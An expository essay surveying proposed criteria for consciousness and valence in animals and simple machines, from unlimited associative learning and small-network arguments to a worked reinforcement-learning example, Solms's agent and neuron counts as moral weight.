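Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a single ability that an animal could not have evolved without also evolving consciousness. They borrow this strategy from research on the origin of life. Biologists broadly agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for life, though they don't agree on how to define it. Unlimited heredity, the ability to produce lineages that vary in open-ended ways, appears to require all of these capacities, so life had begun by the time unlimited heredity evolved.

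Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list eight capacities that they think are jointly enough for consciousness in a living thing:

- broadcasting information widely within the brain
- binding features into objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
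- acting with a body
- distinguishing self from other

Their marker is unlimited associative learning, which has five features. Suppose an insect learns that a striped flower with a certain smell contains nectar. It has learned about a combination of traits (1) that it had never met before (2). If it then learns that a particular rock signals the flower, it is chaining associations (3). If it can connect the smell with nectar that arrives only after the smell has gone, it can learn across a gap in time (4). If it quickly stops visiting when the nectar turns bitter, it can revise the value it has learned (5).

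The marker is plausible because each of its features seems to need some of the eight capacities. An animal that couldn't bind stripes and smell together couldn't learn about the combination, and one without an evaluative system would have no values to revise. On the available evidence, Birch and colleagues attribute this kind of learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that nematodes and sea slugs lack it. Its absence would not show that a nematode feels nothing, because the marker can only be evidence for consciousness, not against it.

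The earlier paper *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) calls this minimal state "sentience" but defines it as any sensory experience. The marker is therefore a test for experience in general. The proposal attributes valence to the evaluative system but doesn't explain why that system's evaluations would be felt.

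The most serious objection is that people learn a good deal unconsciously. The book review *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* cites studies in which people acquired fear responses to images shown too briefly for them to see. If unconscious learning could have all five features, the marker would fail. Birch and colleagues accept this test and predict that when an experimenter hides a stimulus from a person's awareness, the person may still form simple associations with it but won't link events separated in time or build chains of associations. They predict the same for people with blindsight, who respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

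Artificial systems raise a different problem, because a program might learn in an open-ended way with few of the eight capacities. Birch and colleagues reply that such a program would owe its existence to conscious designers, just as a computer virus owes its existence to living ones. This reply protects their claim about evolution, but it means that nobody can use open-ended learning to show that a machine is conscious.

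### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt (2019), in *Subjectivity “Demystified”*, use a separate criterion for affect. They assume that an animal feels good and bad if it can learn new and complex behaviours from rewards and punishments, which they call "global operant learning". They reason that if an animal reacts to a reward and later shows through complex behaviour that it remembers the reward, it must have felt the reward in the first place.

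*Debunking a myth*, by Mallatt and his co-authors, does not count every kind of learning as evidence of consciousness. It argues that Pavlovian conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to signal another, does not require consciousness, so even if plants can learn this way, that is no evidence that they feel anything.

By a second criterion, an animal has sensory experience if its brain combines several senses into detailed maps of the world and the body, in which neighbouring neurons stand for neighbouring places. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) conclude that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet both criteria. Jellyfish, clams and most worms do not. The three groups evolved their complex brains independently, yet all have elaborate sense organs, many levels of processing and large memory regions. Mallatt and Feinberg take this similarity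 as a sign that consciousness can arise in only a few ways.

Key and Brown cite old experiments with octopuses to argue that remembering a reward does not show that the animal felt it. Researchers gave an octopus an electric shock whenever it accepted a certain object, and it learned to push the object away. After they removed a region called the inferior frontal system, the octopus no longer learned this, but a shock still made it swim off, dragging the object with it. Other octopuses, in which the researchers spared that region and removed the rest of the upper brain, could learn to reject the object but could no longer walk or swim.

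Key and Brown argue that if pain caused both the learning and the escape, it would have to arise separately in several parts of the brain, which they find implausible given how those parts are wired. They conclude that learning to avoid something is not evidence of pain. The experiments weaken Feinberg and Mallatt's inference because they show that one response to a shock can occur without the other. But they don't show that the octopus felt nothing, since the operation might have cut the link between felt pain and the control of the arms.

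Mallatt and Feinberg also acknowledge that brain cells which code events as good or bad do not explain good and bad feelings. They regard these cells as only one part of the mechanism, so their criterion identifies animals that probably have such feelings but does not explain what turns the coding into a feeling.

### A model of the moving body

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes Björn Merker's argument that the midbrain is enough for experience even without a cortex, the folded outer layer that makes up most of the human brain. Most neuroscientists place the basis of consciousness much higher in the brain. The midbrain combines information from the senses and directs the animal towards or away from things. Merker gives a particularly important role to one part of it, the superior colliculus.

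Part of his evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. Some of them respond to their surroundings, and Feinberg and Mallatt cite the children's strong emotional behaviour as evidence that affect depends mainly on regions below the cortex.

Barron and Klein extend the argument to insects. They think the midbrain matters because it combines information from several senses into a model of the moving animal in its environment, and sends its output to the systems that control movement. In insects, a brain region called the central complex appears to do the same. So they argue that if the midbrain is enough for experience in vertebrates, the central complex should be enough in insects. Because the argument depends on what a brain does, it can include animals whose brains look nothing like ours. An animal with reflexes but no such model would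 not qualify.

Key and colleagues dispute the first step of this argument. They say that removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates, while damage to the visual cortex can leave a person blind. They add that children with hydranencephaly often keep some cortex. Merker recorded his impressions of five such children but did not analyse scans of their brains, so nobody can rule out that the remaining cortex was responsible for what he observed. If the midbrain isn't sufficient for consciousness in humans, even a good comparison with insects loses its basis. The evidence about blindness is not decisive, though, because Merker could say that a person without visual cortex loses sight but is still conscious of other things.

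Affective sentientists also require valence, which this kind of experience may lack. A system could represent where its body is and where it is heading without anything being good or bad for it. To have valence, it would have to combine this model with the ratings of step 3, as an animal presumably does when it looks for food.

### Circuits that predict their own processing

According to Brian Key and Deborah Brown, a brain that feels pain must be aware of its own processing of the harmful stimulus. They think this awareness depends on prediction, which they explain by analogy with a coal-fired power station. A computer learns to predict the station's output from data on the coal going in and the energy coming out, and engineers use its predictions to control the station. Human operators supervise the computer using wider information, such as deliveries and market prices.

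In a brain, a sensory pathway turns a stimulus *S* into a response *R*. A first model, outside the pathway, predicts that response. A second model takes the place of the human operators and predicts the output of the first, using the stimulus together with information *G* from the rest of the brain:

$$P_1 = f_1(S), \qquad P_2 = f_2(S, G)$$

Each model then adjusts itself to reduce its error, which is $R - P_1$ for the first and $P_1 - P_2$ for the second. For example, if the first model predicts a response of 6 and the pathway produces 8, the error is 2, and the model changes to come closer next time. A table of stored answers would not be enough, because the system must have learned how its inputs lead to its outputs.

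Key and Brown support this with evidence from human vision. The first visual area of the cortex can't produce conscious sight without higher areas, which fits the idea that one level must monitor another. They also compare feeling with walking. Animals that move by contracting their left and right sides in turn need connections that coordinate the two sides, so an anatomist who finds no such connections can conclude that an animal doesn't move that way. Similarly, they say, an animal without the circuits for two levels of prediction can't feel pain.

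This requirement is much stricter than the other three. Humans meet it. Key and Brown locate experience in the cortex of other mammals too, but they exclude octopuses, and Key and colleagues exclude fruit flies and insects with similar brains.

The circuits are meant to be necessary for feeling, not sufficient, so a power station with two layers of prediction isn't a counterexample. It is harder to explain why they should be necessary. Damage to higher cortical areas shows what human experience depends on, but a simpler brain might produce a simpler experience in another way. Birch and colleagues raise a similar objection to higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents that state. They see no convincing evidence that this representation is needed. Key and Brown distinguish their view from the best-known higher-order theory, but their view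 needs the same kind of evidence. Key and colleagues also concede that their model may be deficient and that knowledge of insect brains may be incomplete.

### Where the photodiode and the thermostat fail

The loop photodiode passes the first two steps because it detects light and its detector turns on. It fails the third because neither of its states is better or worse for it.

Reversing the signal disrupts what a thermostat does, but not what a photodiode does. If we rebuild the photodiode so that its detector turns on in the dark, it works just as well as before. But if we reverse a thermostat so that it switches the heating on when the room is too warm, the room moves away from the set temperature instead of towards it.

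| Step | Photodiode with a loop | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Yes | Yes |
| Reacting | Yes | Yes |
| Rating | No | It has a sign, but the standard is its owner's |
| Weighing | No | No, because it tracks only one quantity |
| Learning | No, although it briefly stores a past state | No |
| Redirecting behaviour as a whole | No | Only trivially, because it has one thing to do |

But the thermostat's rating, like its aim, serves the people in the room, not the device. In a basic model the rating also has no intensity, since the switch is in the same position whether the room is one degree too cold or fifteen.

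An engineer could fix both faults. Suppose a thermostat's own circuits break down in the cold, and it heats its casing more strongly the colder it gets. It has a signed and graded signal about something that affects its own survival. That comes close to the third step, but the device still has nothing to weigh against warmth, and it never learns. It also can't change the signal without changing the temperature, whereas a person can take a painkiller to dull pain without treating its cause.

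Neither the thermostat nor the photodiode qualifies under any of the four proposals. Key and Brown compare awareness with how an air-conditioning system monitors a building's rooms, and they say that a car's temperature gauge has a low level of awareness. But a thermostat doesn't predict its own processing, let alone its own predictions. The photodiode's "predictor", which never compares a forecast with the result, doesn't either.

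A photodiode with an experience could therefore at most resemble the patient with pain asymbolia, who senses something but doesn't mind it, and it would sense far less. The thermostat comes closer to valence, although IIT gives no reason to think it has more experience. A few lines of code might be enough to move the thermostat further up the steps, which matters for theories such as Mark Solms's that tie feeling to how a system regulates its own needs.

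## Whether a very simple machine could meet a functional definition of feeling

A thermostat lacks most of the steps from detection to valence, but an engineer could easily add them. A very simple machine could probably meet any functional definition of feeling that is short enough to write down. We would then have to accept that the machine feels or concede that the definition is incomplete.

### The small-network argument

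Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, turned this problem into a test for theories of consciousness. For each of several leading theories, they described a network of a handful of units that has the feature the theory relies on, though few people would call the network conscious.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
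| Feedback between neurons | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat |
| Competition in which the winner settles into a stable state with its inputs | Seven neurons: three that compete, three that supply input and one that regulates them |
| Complexity | Nine neurons in three clusters |

The thermostat here is just a sensor connected to a switch, like the two-part photodiode, plus a heater that changes the room temperature the sensor measures, which completes a feedback loop.

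Herzog and colleagues designed the nine-neuron network to score highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi and Edelman proposed in 1998, before IIT. The measure is high for clusters that have many possible states and only weak links to everything else. In each cluster, three neurons settle on a shared state one bit at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds and each later vote takes half as long as the one before, so the neurons can settle on any number of bits in under 200 milliseconds. This example is less convincing than the others because the network is small only in its number of parts. To settle on 20 bits, each neuron would need about a million distinguishable states, and the last vote would take about 0.0002 milliseconds, which no real neuron could manage.

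Requiring attention or cognition in a functional definition of feeling does little to exclude very simple machines. A second small group of cells can provide attention through one extra input, and a pocket calculator is better than most people at the cognitive task of finding the square root of 2.

The argument counts only against the claim that some feature is enough for consciousness. Stephen Grossberg, whose work inspired the seven-neuron example, held that all conscious states are stable states of this kind, but not that all such states are conscious. Herzog and colleagues themselves think feedback and complexity are important, and probably necessary, but not enough on their own.

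Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, later made the argument one of four tests they applied to 13 theories. They found that a theory can often avoid it only by running into another problem. Higher-order theories, for example, require a thought about the mental state. If "thought" means any internal state that represents another, a two-stage network has one. If it means the elaborate process found in human brains, we can no longer use the theory to work out which other animals are conscious. "Rating something as bad" is ambiguous in the same way. A few lines of code can do it on a loose reading, but on a strict reading perhaps only mammals can.

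A theorist can also accept that small networks are conscious, but must then say which ones. Doerig and colleagues object that no data could guide the choice. Experiments on consciousness compare cases in which a person sees something with cases in which the same thing affects the person's brain without being consciously seen, and nobody can make that comparison in a network of five neurons.

### A program that learns to avoid damage

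Even a very simple learning program can have the marks of valence. Suppose one controls a simulated robot on a floor with two squares, one cool and one hot. At each step the robot can stay or move. Ending a step on the hot square produces a "damage" signal of −10, and ending it on the cool square produces 0.

The program keeps four numbers, one for each action on each square. Each number, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates how well things will go if the robot is on square *s* and takes action *a*. All four start at 0, and after every step the program corrects one of them:

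$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the signal, *s*′ is the square where the robot ends up, and the "max" term is the estimate for the best action there. The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes, and γ makes later signals count for less than immediate ones. In this example, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

The robot first moves from the cool square to the hot one. The best estimate for the hot square is still 0, so the estimate for moving becomes

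$$0 + 0.5\,[\,-10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0\,] = -5$$

Staying is still worth 0, so the program now prefers to stay. Such programs usually try a random action now and then, and the next time one takes the robot from the cool square to the hot one, the estimate becomes

$$-5 + 0.5\,[\,-10 + 0.9 \times 0 - (-5)\,] = -7.5$$

The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and the program's estimate. It was −10 the first time and −5 the second, and it shrinks toward zero as the estimate approaches −10.

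This resembles animal learning in mechanism as well as behaviour. Tomasik (2014) explains in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely follow a prediction error of this kind. He adds that learning is different from liking. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a reward, its dopamine rises at the cue, though the pleasure comes mainly from the reward itself. So if anything in the program corresponds to pain, it is probably the signal *r* rather than the error, though *r* is just a number that the programmer attached to a square.

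| Mark of valence | The four-number program |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Yes |
| Reacting | Yes, once it has learned |
| Rating | Yes in degree, but what counts as zero is arbitrary |
| Weighing | Yes, if several signals feed into *r* |
| Learning | Yes, but nothing carries over to an unfamiliar square |
| Redirecting behaviour as a whole | No |
| Acting on the state itself, as when a person takes a painkiller | No |

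The robot can weigh food against damage. If the hot square holds food worth 4, the total signal there is −6 and the robot learns to stay away, but if the food is worth 12, the total is 2 and the robot goes there despite the damage. The hermit crabs that tolerated stronger shocks in better shells made a similar trade-off.

The rating is less like an animal's than it looks. Suppose we leave out the food and add 10 to every signal, so that the cool square gives 10 and the hot square gives 0. If the program runs indefinitely, all four estimates end up 100 higher. From the cool square, staying is worth 100 and moving is worth 90, instead of 0 and −10. The robot behaves exactly as it did before, although the program no longer contains a negative number. The hot square is still worse than the cool one. But for a person, being burned is very different from missing a treat, and the program doesn't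 determine whether the robot suffers on the hot square or merely enjoys itself less.

A programmer could easily add the other missing marks. A single "caution" variable that rises after damage, fades slowly and makes random actions rarer would work somewhat like a mood. An action that turns down the damage signal but has some drawback would work like a painkiller. The program would then have nearly every mark in the table and still fit on a page.

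### Why some people accept the result

Chalmers took up the thermostat in response to the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had proposed small neural networks as models of consciousness. One of Lloyd's examples was NETtalk, a network for English pronunciation. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asks why anyone who accepts such networks as models of consciousness shouldn't accept a thermostat too, since it also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output.

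He looks for a functional requirement that would exclude it. Requiring the ability to report an experience is too much, since dogs and cats can't do so. Requiring the ability to think about an experience also seems too much, because people experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about them. Requiring complexity doesn't help unless we can say what the complexity is for. Life needs it because adaptation and reproduction do, but nobody has identified the corresponding function for experience. The essential part of a process such as colour vision seems to be telling things apart and using the result to control behaviour, which a thermostat does with hot and cold.

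Chalmers concludes only that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. His argument weakens the reasons for ruling this out but gives little reason to believe it, since thermostats might fail to meet some requirement for experience that we haven't identified. He also denies that such simple models explain why there is any experience at all, and thinks more complex models would have the same problem. An affective sentientist, who holds that only beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences are moral patients, could accept that a thermostat has experience and still deny that it is a moral patient.

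Tomasik goes further and gives simple learning programs some moral weight. He argues that "conscious" is a category like "table", which things can fit better or worse, rather than a basic ingredient of the world. People see a face in toast that appears to have two eyes and a mouth, even if the nose is missing. Similarly, he thinks a program with a few of the abilities we associate with minds is very slightly conscious.

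One of Tomasik's examples is a program that stores a "mood" and uses it to choose between "smile" and "cry". In a sense the program reads its own emotional state, but Tomasik wouldn't call it appreciably conscious. Another example is a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It compares the reward from each sensor with that sensor's past average, broadcasts the reward that differs most from its average to the rest of its program, and keeps a log that it can print on request. In outline, this is what global workspace theory requires. Tomasik considers the robot marginally sentient and thinks that present-day learning programs have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance".

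He points out that such programs also satisfy much of Zimmermann's well-known definition of pain, which mentions protective reactions, learned avoidance and changes in behaviour. The four-number program avoids the hot square, but the definition begins with "an aversive sensory experience", and nothing in the program shows that it has one.

Tomasik's view depends on the idea that anything that resembles a conscious system is slightly conscious. That may be right if consciousness is a loose category like "table". But someone who agrees with him that the mind is physical could think of consciousness as a particular process, like burning. A system could then have some of what consciousness requires without being conscious at all, just as dry wood surrounded by oxygen has two of the things a fire needs but isn't burning.

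Doerig and colleagues point out that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems. Tomasik is willing to accept this. He thinks people don't notice these subsystems because, like other people's experiences, they aren't connected to the parts of the brain that speak and remember.

In support, he notes that some patients given the sedative midazolam during an endoscopy moan or scream with pain but remember nothing afterwards. This shows that pain can occur without leaving a memory that anyone can report, but not that a part of the brain can feel pain on its own, because the patients were probably conscious as a whole.

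### Why others take it as a refutation

Herzog and colleagues assume that their small networks are not conscious, and conclude that the theories are incomplete. The biologist Shelley Adamo makes a similar argument about behaviour in the debate over insect pain. Engineers can build robots that show pain behaviour, and we don't normally conclude that the robots are in pain, so the same behaviour in an insect is only weak evidence of pain.

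Defenders of insects can reply that a robot's designers may have chosen its behaviour because it looks like pain, while no one designed insects to look that way. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it is weaker for the four-number program. Its programmer wanted it to avoid damage, which is also roughly what natural selection favours in animals.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects to treating a system's checks on itself as feeling. In *Doing and Feeling*, he writes that unfelt "internal inspection", whether in a burglar alarm or a chatbot, is a nonsentient state like most others in the universe. This description fits Tomasik's mood program, which only reads a variable, but it is less helpful in harder cases because it already assumes that the inspection is unfelt.

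Our response to the program should depend on how well the evidence supports the definition. Researchers connected learning and weighing with feeling by studying humans and other animals, in which these functions occur alongside much else. Those studies don't show what happens when almost everything else is missing, so they are weak support for feeling in the four-number program, but they don't prove that it feels nothing.

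### More detail, more functions or more parts

One reply is that the program doesn't really do what an animal does. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that two systems never have simply "the same" function, because we can always describe what they do in more or less detail. A process may take a millisecond longer in one system than in the other, or two events that coincide in one may happen slightly apart in the other. The four-number program and a rat that avoids a shock match only in a very rough description, and they differ enormously in a more detailed one.

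Godfrey-Smith uses the same point against Chalmers's thought experiment in which machines replace a person's neurons one by one. The replacements would never do exactly the same thing as the neurons, and small differences would build up. So we can't assume the person's experience would stay the same.

It is hard to decide how much detail a functional definition of feeling should require. A very simple program can meet a definition that requires too little, but adding too much detail means that not even two humans match. We need a reason to think that certain details matter to feeling, and the definition alone doesn't provide one.

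Tomasik suggests requiring many abilities at once, because simple tests are easy to cheat. Animals pass the mirror test by noticing a mark on their own face in a mirror. An engineer could build a robot that recognises such a mark, touches its face and does nothing else of interest. A robot that passed many variations of the test, using general methods rather than a separate trick for each, would be much more impressive.

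This is sensible advice about evidence, but a very simple program could still meet the definition. If each of ten functions takes ten lines of code, a program with all ten takes about a hundred. The list is hard to satisfy only if the functions have to work together in new situations, as in unlimited associative learning, and then most of the difficulty is in getting them to work together.

Requiring more parts doesn't help by itself either. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no reason to think this line would be more conscious than a line of three neurons.

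### A living body

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith describes how artificial intelligence seemed to separate mind from life. If a nonliving machine could reason, computation rather than life appeared to link the mental and the physical. Several philosophers and neuroscientists now think this separation went too far.

Godfrey-Smith suspects that feeling depends on a combination of two kinds of brain activity. Neurons signal to one another across synapses, much as units in an artificial network pass signals, but brains also have electrical rhythms that spread across large regions. An experience includes, all at once, what we are attending to, a background, a sense of our body and a mood. He thinks a brain-wide pattern open to many influences would explain this better than separate signals do.

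His evidence comes partly from fruit flies. Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, which let them tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers associated the smaller object with reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain, the flies attended to it more often. A faster rhythm produced by the brain itself then synchronized with the smaller object's flicker. This connects the rhythms with attention, but the flies might attend to things without feeling anything.

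He concludes that a machine as likely to be conscious as a fly would need different hardware from today's computers, though it might not have to be alive. If he is right, the four-number program would fail no matter how much code its programmer added, because a computer running it has no such rhythms.

Tomasik finds biological requirements for feeling implausible. He says that pointing to the electrochemistry of brains names what we don't understand without explaining it. That objection is fair against the bare claim that only living tissue can feel, but less fair against Godfrey-Smith, who says which features matter and why.

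A biological requirement can exclude computers, but it doesn't by itself exclude tiny living things. Bacteria are alive, and three connected neurons in a dish could fire in rhythm. Godfrey-Smith would presumably answer that three neurons have no large-scale activity, which again raises the question of how much is enough.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties feeling to the way a living body keeps itself going. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) reports that he nevertheless allows that a robot could be "artificially alive" and conscious if it really had to maintain its energy and structure. On this view, the four-number program fails because nothing happens to it when it receives a damage signal. The computer stays at the same temperature and the program keeps running.

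### Solms and the agent with three needs

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks that feeling is the most basic form of consciousness and that a fairly simple machine could have it. Closer To Truth lists some of his evidence, including animals without a cortex and comas that follow tiny injuries to the brainstem. On his theory, feeling begins with homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as temperature and oxygen within safe limits.

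Reflexes can handle most of this work, because evolution has already supplied the right response. They fail when something unusual happens, as when an animal is caught in a burning building and normal breathing no longer works. An animal that can register whether its attempts to escape are making things better or worse can change course before it dies. Solms and colleagues say that feeling does this job, and they give it three characteristics:

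- **Valence.** Running out of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe.
- **Quality.** The animal has several needs and cannot add them together. Suppose it scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation, or 16 out of 20 in all. If it moves away from the flames and its overheating falls to 2, the total drops to 10, but it is still suffocating.
- **Priority.** Only the need that currently matters most is felt. A lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture ends.

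The four-number program lacks the second characteristic, because food can cancel out damage in a single total. Tomasik's three-sensor robot comes much closer, since it tracks three quantities separately and attends to the most unusual one. Solms's theory also requires uncertainty. The system has to infer the state of its own body from limited signals, and a feeling, in this theory, is its changing confidence that it is meeting its needs.

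Solms and colleagues have been building an agent along these lines, with three competing needs, in a simplified virtual world. The agent can't directly observe the true state of its simulated body or surroundings and receives only a limited set of signals from them. It estimates which need is most pressing, chooses a plan it predicts will keep it within safe limits, and revises the estimate and the plan as new signals arrive. It ultimately compares plans by a single number, but calculates that number from a model that keeps the needs distinct.

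In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness, experts chose hedonic place preference as the most convincing single test of feeling. Zebrafish, for example, return to a place where they received a drug that meets no nutritional need, apparently because they liked its effects. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would also return to a place where signals had once indicated that a need would be met, even after the signals stopped indicating this. Their 2026 paper explains why they expect this but does not report the agent doing it.

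The four-number program would pass a crude version of the test, because it learns to go to a square that sends a false food signal worth 5 but provides no food. Solms and colleagues agree that passing isn't decisive, since a machine with a faulty sensor could do it without feeling anything. They think feeling depends on the mechanism behind the behaviour, and that even the place preference is unnecessary. An agent that is pushed away from its preferred state and has to work out its condition under uncertainty may already feel something.

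The small-network argument is therefore easy to make against this theory. A program with two needs, two unreliable sensors and a running estimate of each need would have the theory's main ingredients without being much longer than the four-number program. Solms and colleagues describe their own architecture as relatively simple and seem willing to accept this consequence.

Their case depends on the claim that any state with the three characteristics is a feeling. But "bad for the animal" can mean that something threatens the animal's survival or that it feels bad to the animal. Uprooting is bad for a plant in the first sense, but this doesn't show that the plant feels it. Solms and colleagues say they use words such as "subjective" in a deliberately modest sense, which makes it easier to show that the agent has subjective states but harder to conclude that it feels them. They also note that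 the agent's adjustments don't come from representing its own uncertainty, and that the current version doesn't observe that uncertainty, so it is unclear what would make the agent feel it.

The agent doesn't meet Seth's condition either, because his concession was about physical robots with real energy needs and the agent's "survival" is simulated. Its designers could give it a body, which would better test whether the two sides still disagree.

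The company Conscium helped to fund the work, and Solms advises the company, according to PRISM's *Engineering Consciousness*. These ties are a good reason to want other groups to test the agent, though they don't weaken the argument.

### How the Digital Consciousness Model scores simple systems

The research organisation Rethink Priorities released the Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026. The model combines 13 "stances", or views about what counts as evidence of consciousness, rather than choosing one definition (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*). Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 observable properties. The model uses these estimates to assess whether the system has broader features such as learning or agency, and then updates the probability that it is conscious under each stance.

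On the "simple valence" stance, signs that a system represents things as good or bad are evidence of consciousness. The most important feature is evaluative cognition, the ability to judge things as better or worse, but learning and agency also count. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that designers can make a system look as if it has feelings, but someone who takes this stance accepts apparent signs of valence more or less at face value.

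Every system starts with a probability of one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. In the model's approximate figures, a feature weighted as heavily as this stance weights evaluative cognition multiplies the odds by about 6.7 if present and about 0.3 if absent. If nothing else mattered, finding the feature would raise the probability to about 57%, and ruling it out would lower it to about 6%.

The simplest of the four systems scored is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and following a script. Its probability was at most 0.03 on any stance and 0.006 overall. The overall figures, which weight the stances by how plausible experts found them, were 0.08 for the large language models of 2024, 0.49 for chickens and 0.85 for humans. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking these values literally, because the values depend heavily on the starting probability, which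 the researchers chose partly to make differences easy to see. Changing the starting probability did not change the order of the four systems.

ELIZA's low score shows that talking like a person isn't enough to score highly on the model. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles simple valence, because ELIZA has no rewards and never learns. The four-number program would be a harder case, since it learns, has preferences and acts on them. Shiller and colleagues cite the small-network argument and accept that there are trivial ways to satisfy every stance. In their model, a feature counts as present only when a system has it "to a sufficient degree", and they aimed for a standard that was neither too strict nor too lenient. The four-number program could score close to ELIZA or far above it, depending on where they set that standard.

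## Why the number of neurons does not settle the matter

Many people who doubt that a nematode can feel anything would say that it is too small. The number of neurons is an obvious measure of size among animals, and some writers have proposed using it to decide how much each species' welfare should count. Rethink Priorities examined this proposal in a project on comparing welfare across species. In the full report, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver constructs the best arguments he can for the proposal, because its supporters have published few of their own.

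### The case for counting

Supporters treat neuron count as a rough stand-in for moral weight. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this measure a unit of human welfare would count about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare.

Shriver illustrates this with a choice between raising the welfare of ten humans by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 units. The chickens gain 10,000, which is worth about 26 after dividing by 390, so the method favours the chickens. (Shriver's report gives half this figure by mistake and therefore favours the humans.)

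The philosopher William MacAskill, who suggested the method as a very rough heuristic, offers a simple reason for it. If pain consists of activity in neurons, it shouldn't matter whether those neurons belong to one human or to four hundred chickens. Shriver adds three arguments:

- **Intelligence.** Animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and many people think that more intelligent animals matter more.
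- **Amount of experience.** If consciousness is a physical property of neural tissue, more tissue might produce more of it, or make pleasure and pain stronger.
- **Thresholds.** Every capacity that matters to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. Pain, for example, seems to need a representation of the body, a way to register intensity and a connection to behaviour. An animal with more neurons has probably passed more of these thresholds.

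Neuron counts also match common intuitions fairly well, since they rank humans above chimpanzees, then dogs, chickens and fruit flies. Shriver gives this match little weight, because a ranking by cuteness would fit many of the same intuitions.

### Shriver's replies

The argument from intelligence has two weaknesses. First, a brain's processing power also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far signals travel, and how soon a neuron can fire again, and small brains have an advantage in some of these respects. Second, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that, within a species, researchers have found the expected link between neuron count and cognitive performance in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice.

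Even if neuron counts did track intelligence, we don't usually think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence can also make suffering easier to bear, as when people in pain remind themselves that it will soon be over.

Brain scans offer some evidence about the amount of experience. Some studies have found thicker cortex in people who are more sensitive to heat pain, but studies of chronic pain more often find reduced volume in regions associated with pain. Activity in several regions rises as a person reports more pain, but two people who give the same rating can show very different activity. In 2013, Wager and colleagues identified acute physical pain from brain activity with more than 90% accuracy. Their method relied on both decreases and increases in activity across regions, so it tracked a pattern rather than total activity.

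Shriver also describes a small network in which a chain of five extra neurons replaces one direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always triggers the next, so the network still produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It now has 13 neurons instead of 8, but he finds it implausible that its moral weight has also risen by 62.5%.

Shriver accepts that evolution and development tend to remove useless neurons, so extra neurons in a real brain usually do something. But what they do may have nothing to do with feeling. Larger bodies, for instance, need more neurons for basic sensation and movement.

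Someone who identifies consciousness with a physical property of neurons could also insist that the longer chain contains more experience. But many experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so an affective sentientist would still need to know which neurons produce valence.

Shriver accepts the point about thresholds. But if certain capacities are what matter, researchers can test for them directly, and bees have shown several abilities that people once thought required a large brain. He concludes that neuron counts should be one input among several. He also thinks using them would be better than giving animals no weight, as most economic analyses do.

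### Most human neurons are in the cerebellum

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) puts the average human brain at 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them, or 80%, are in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex has 16.3 billion, and the rest of the brain has only 0.7 billion.

Yet people can live without a cerebellum. *Looking at Cerebellar Malformations through Text-Mined Interactomes of Mice and Humans* mentions the autopsy of a 38-year-old who had died in an electrical accident. This person had virtually no cerebellum but had apparently managed all the ordinary activities of life.

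Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, warn against concluding that people born with little or no cerebellum are unaffected. Every well-studied case involved both movement problems, such as late walking or slurred speech, and cognitive problems, such as delayed language. The evidence is also limited. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that the condition is rare and often fatal, and that small remnants of the cerebellum usually survive.

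People without a cerebellum lack about four-fifths of the usual number of neurons, but they learn to walk and talk, and nobody seriously doubts that they are conscious. If moral weight were proportional to the number of neurons, they would matter about a fifth as much as anyone else, which is absurd.

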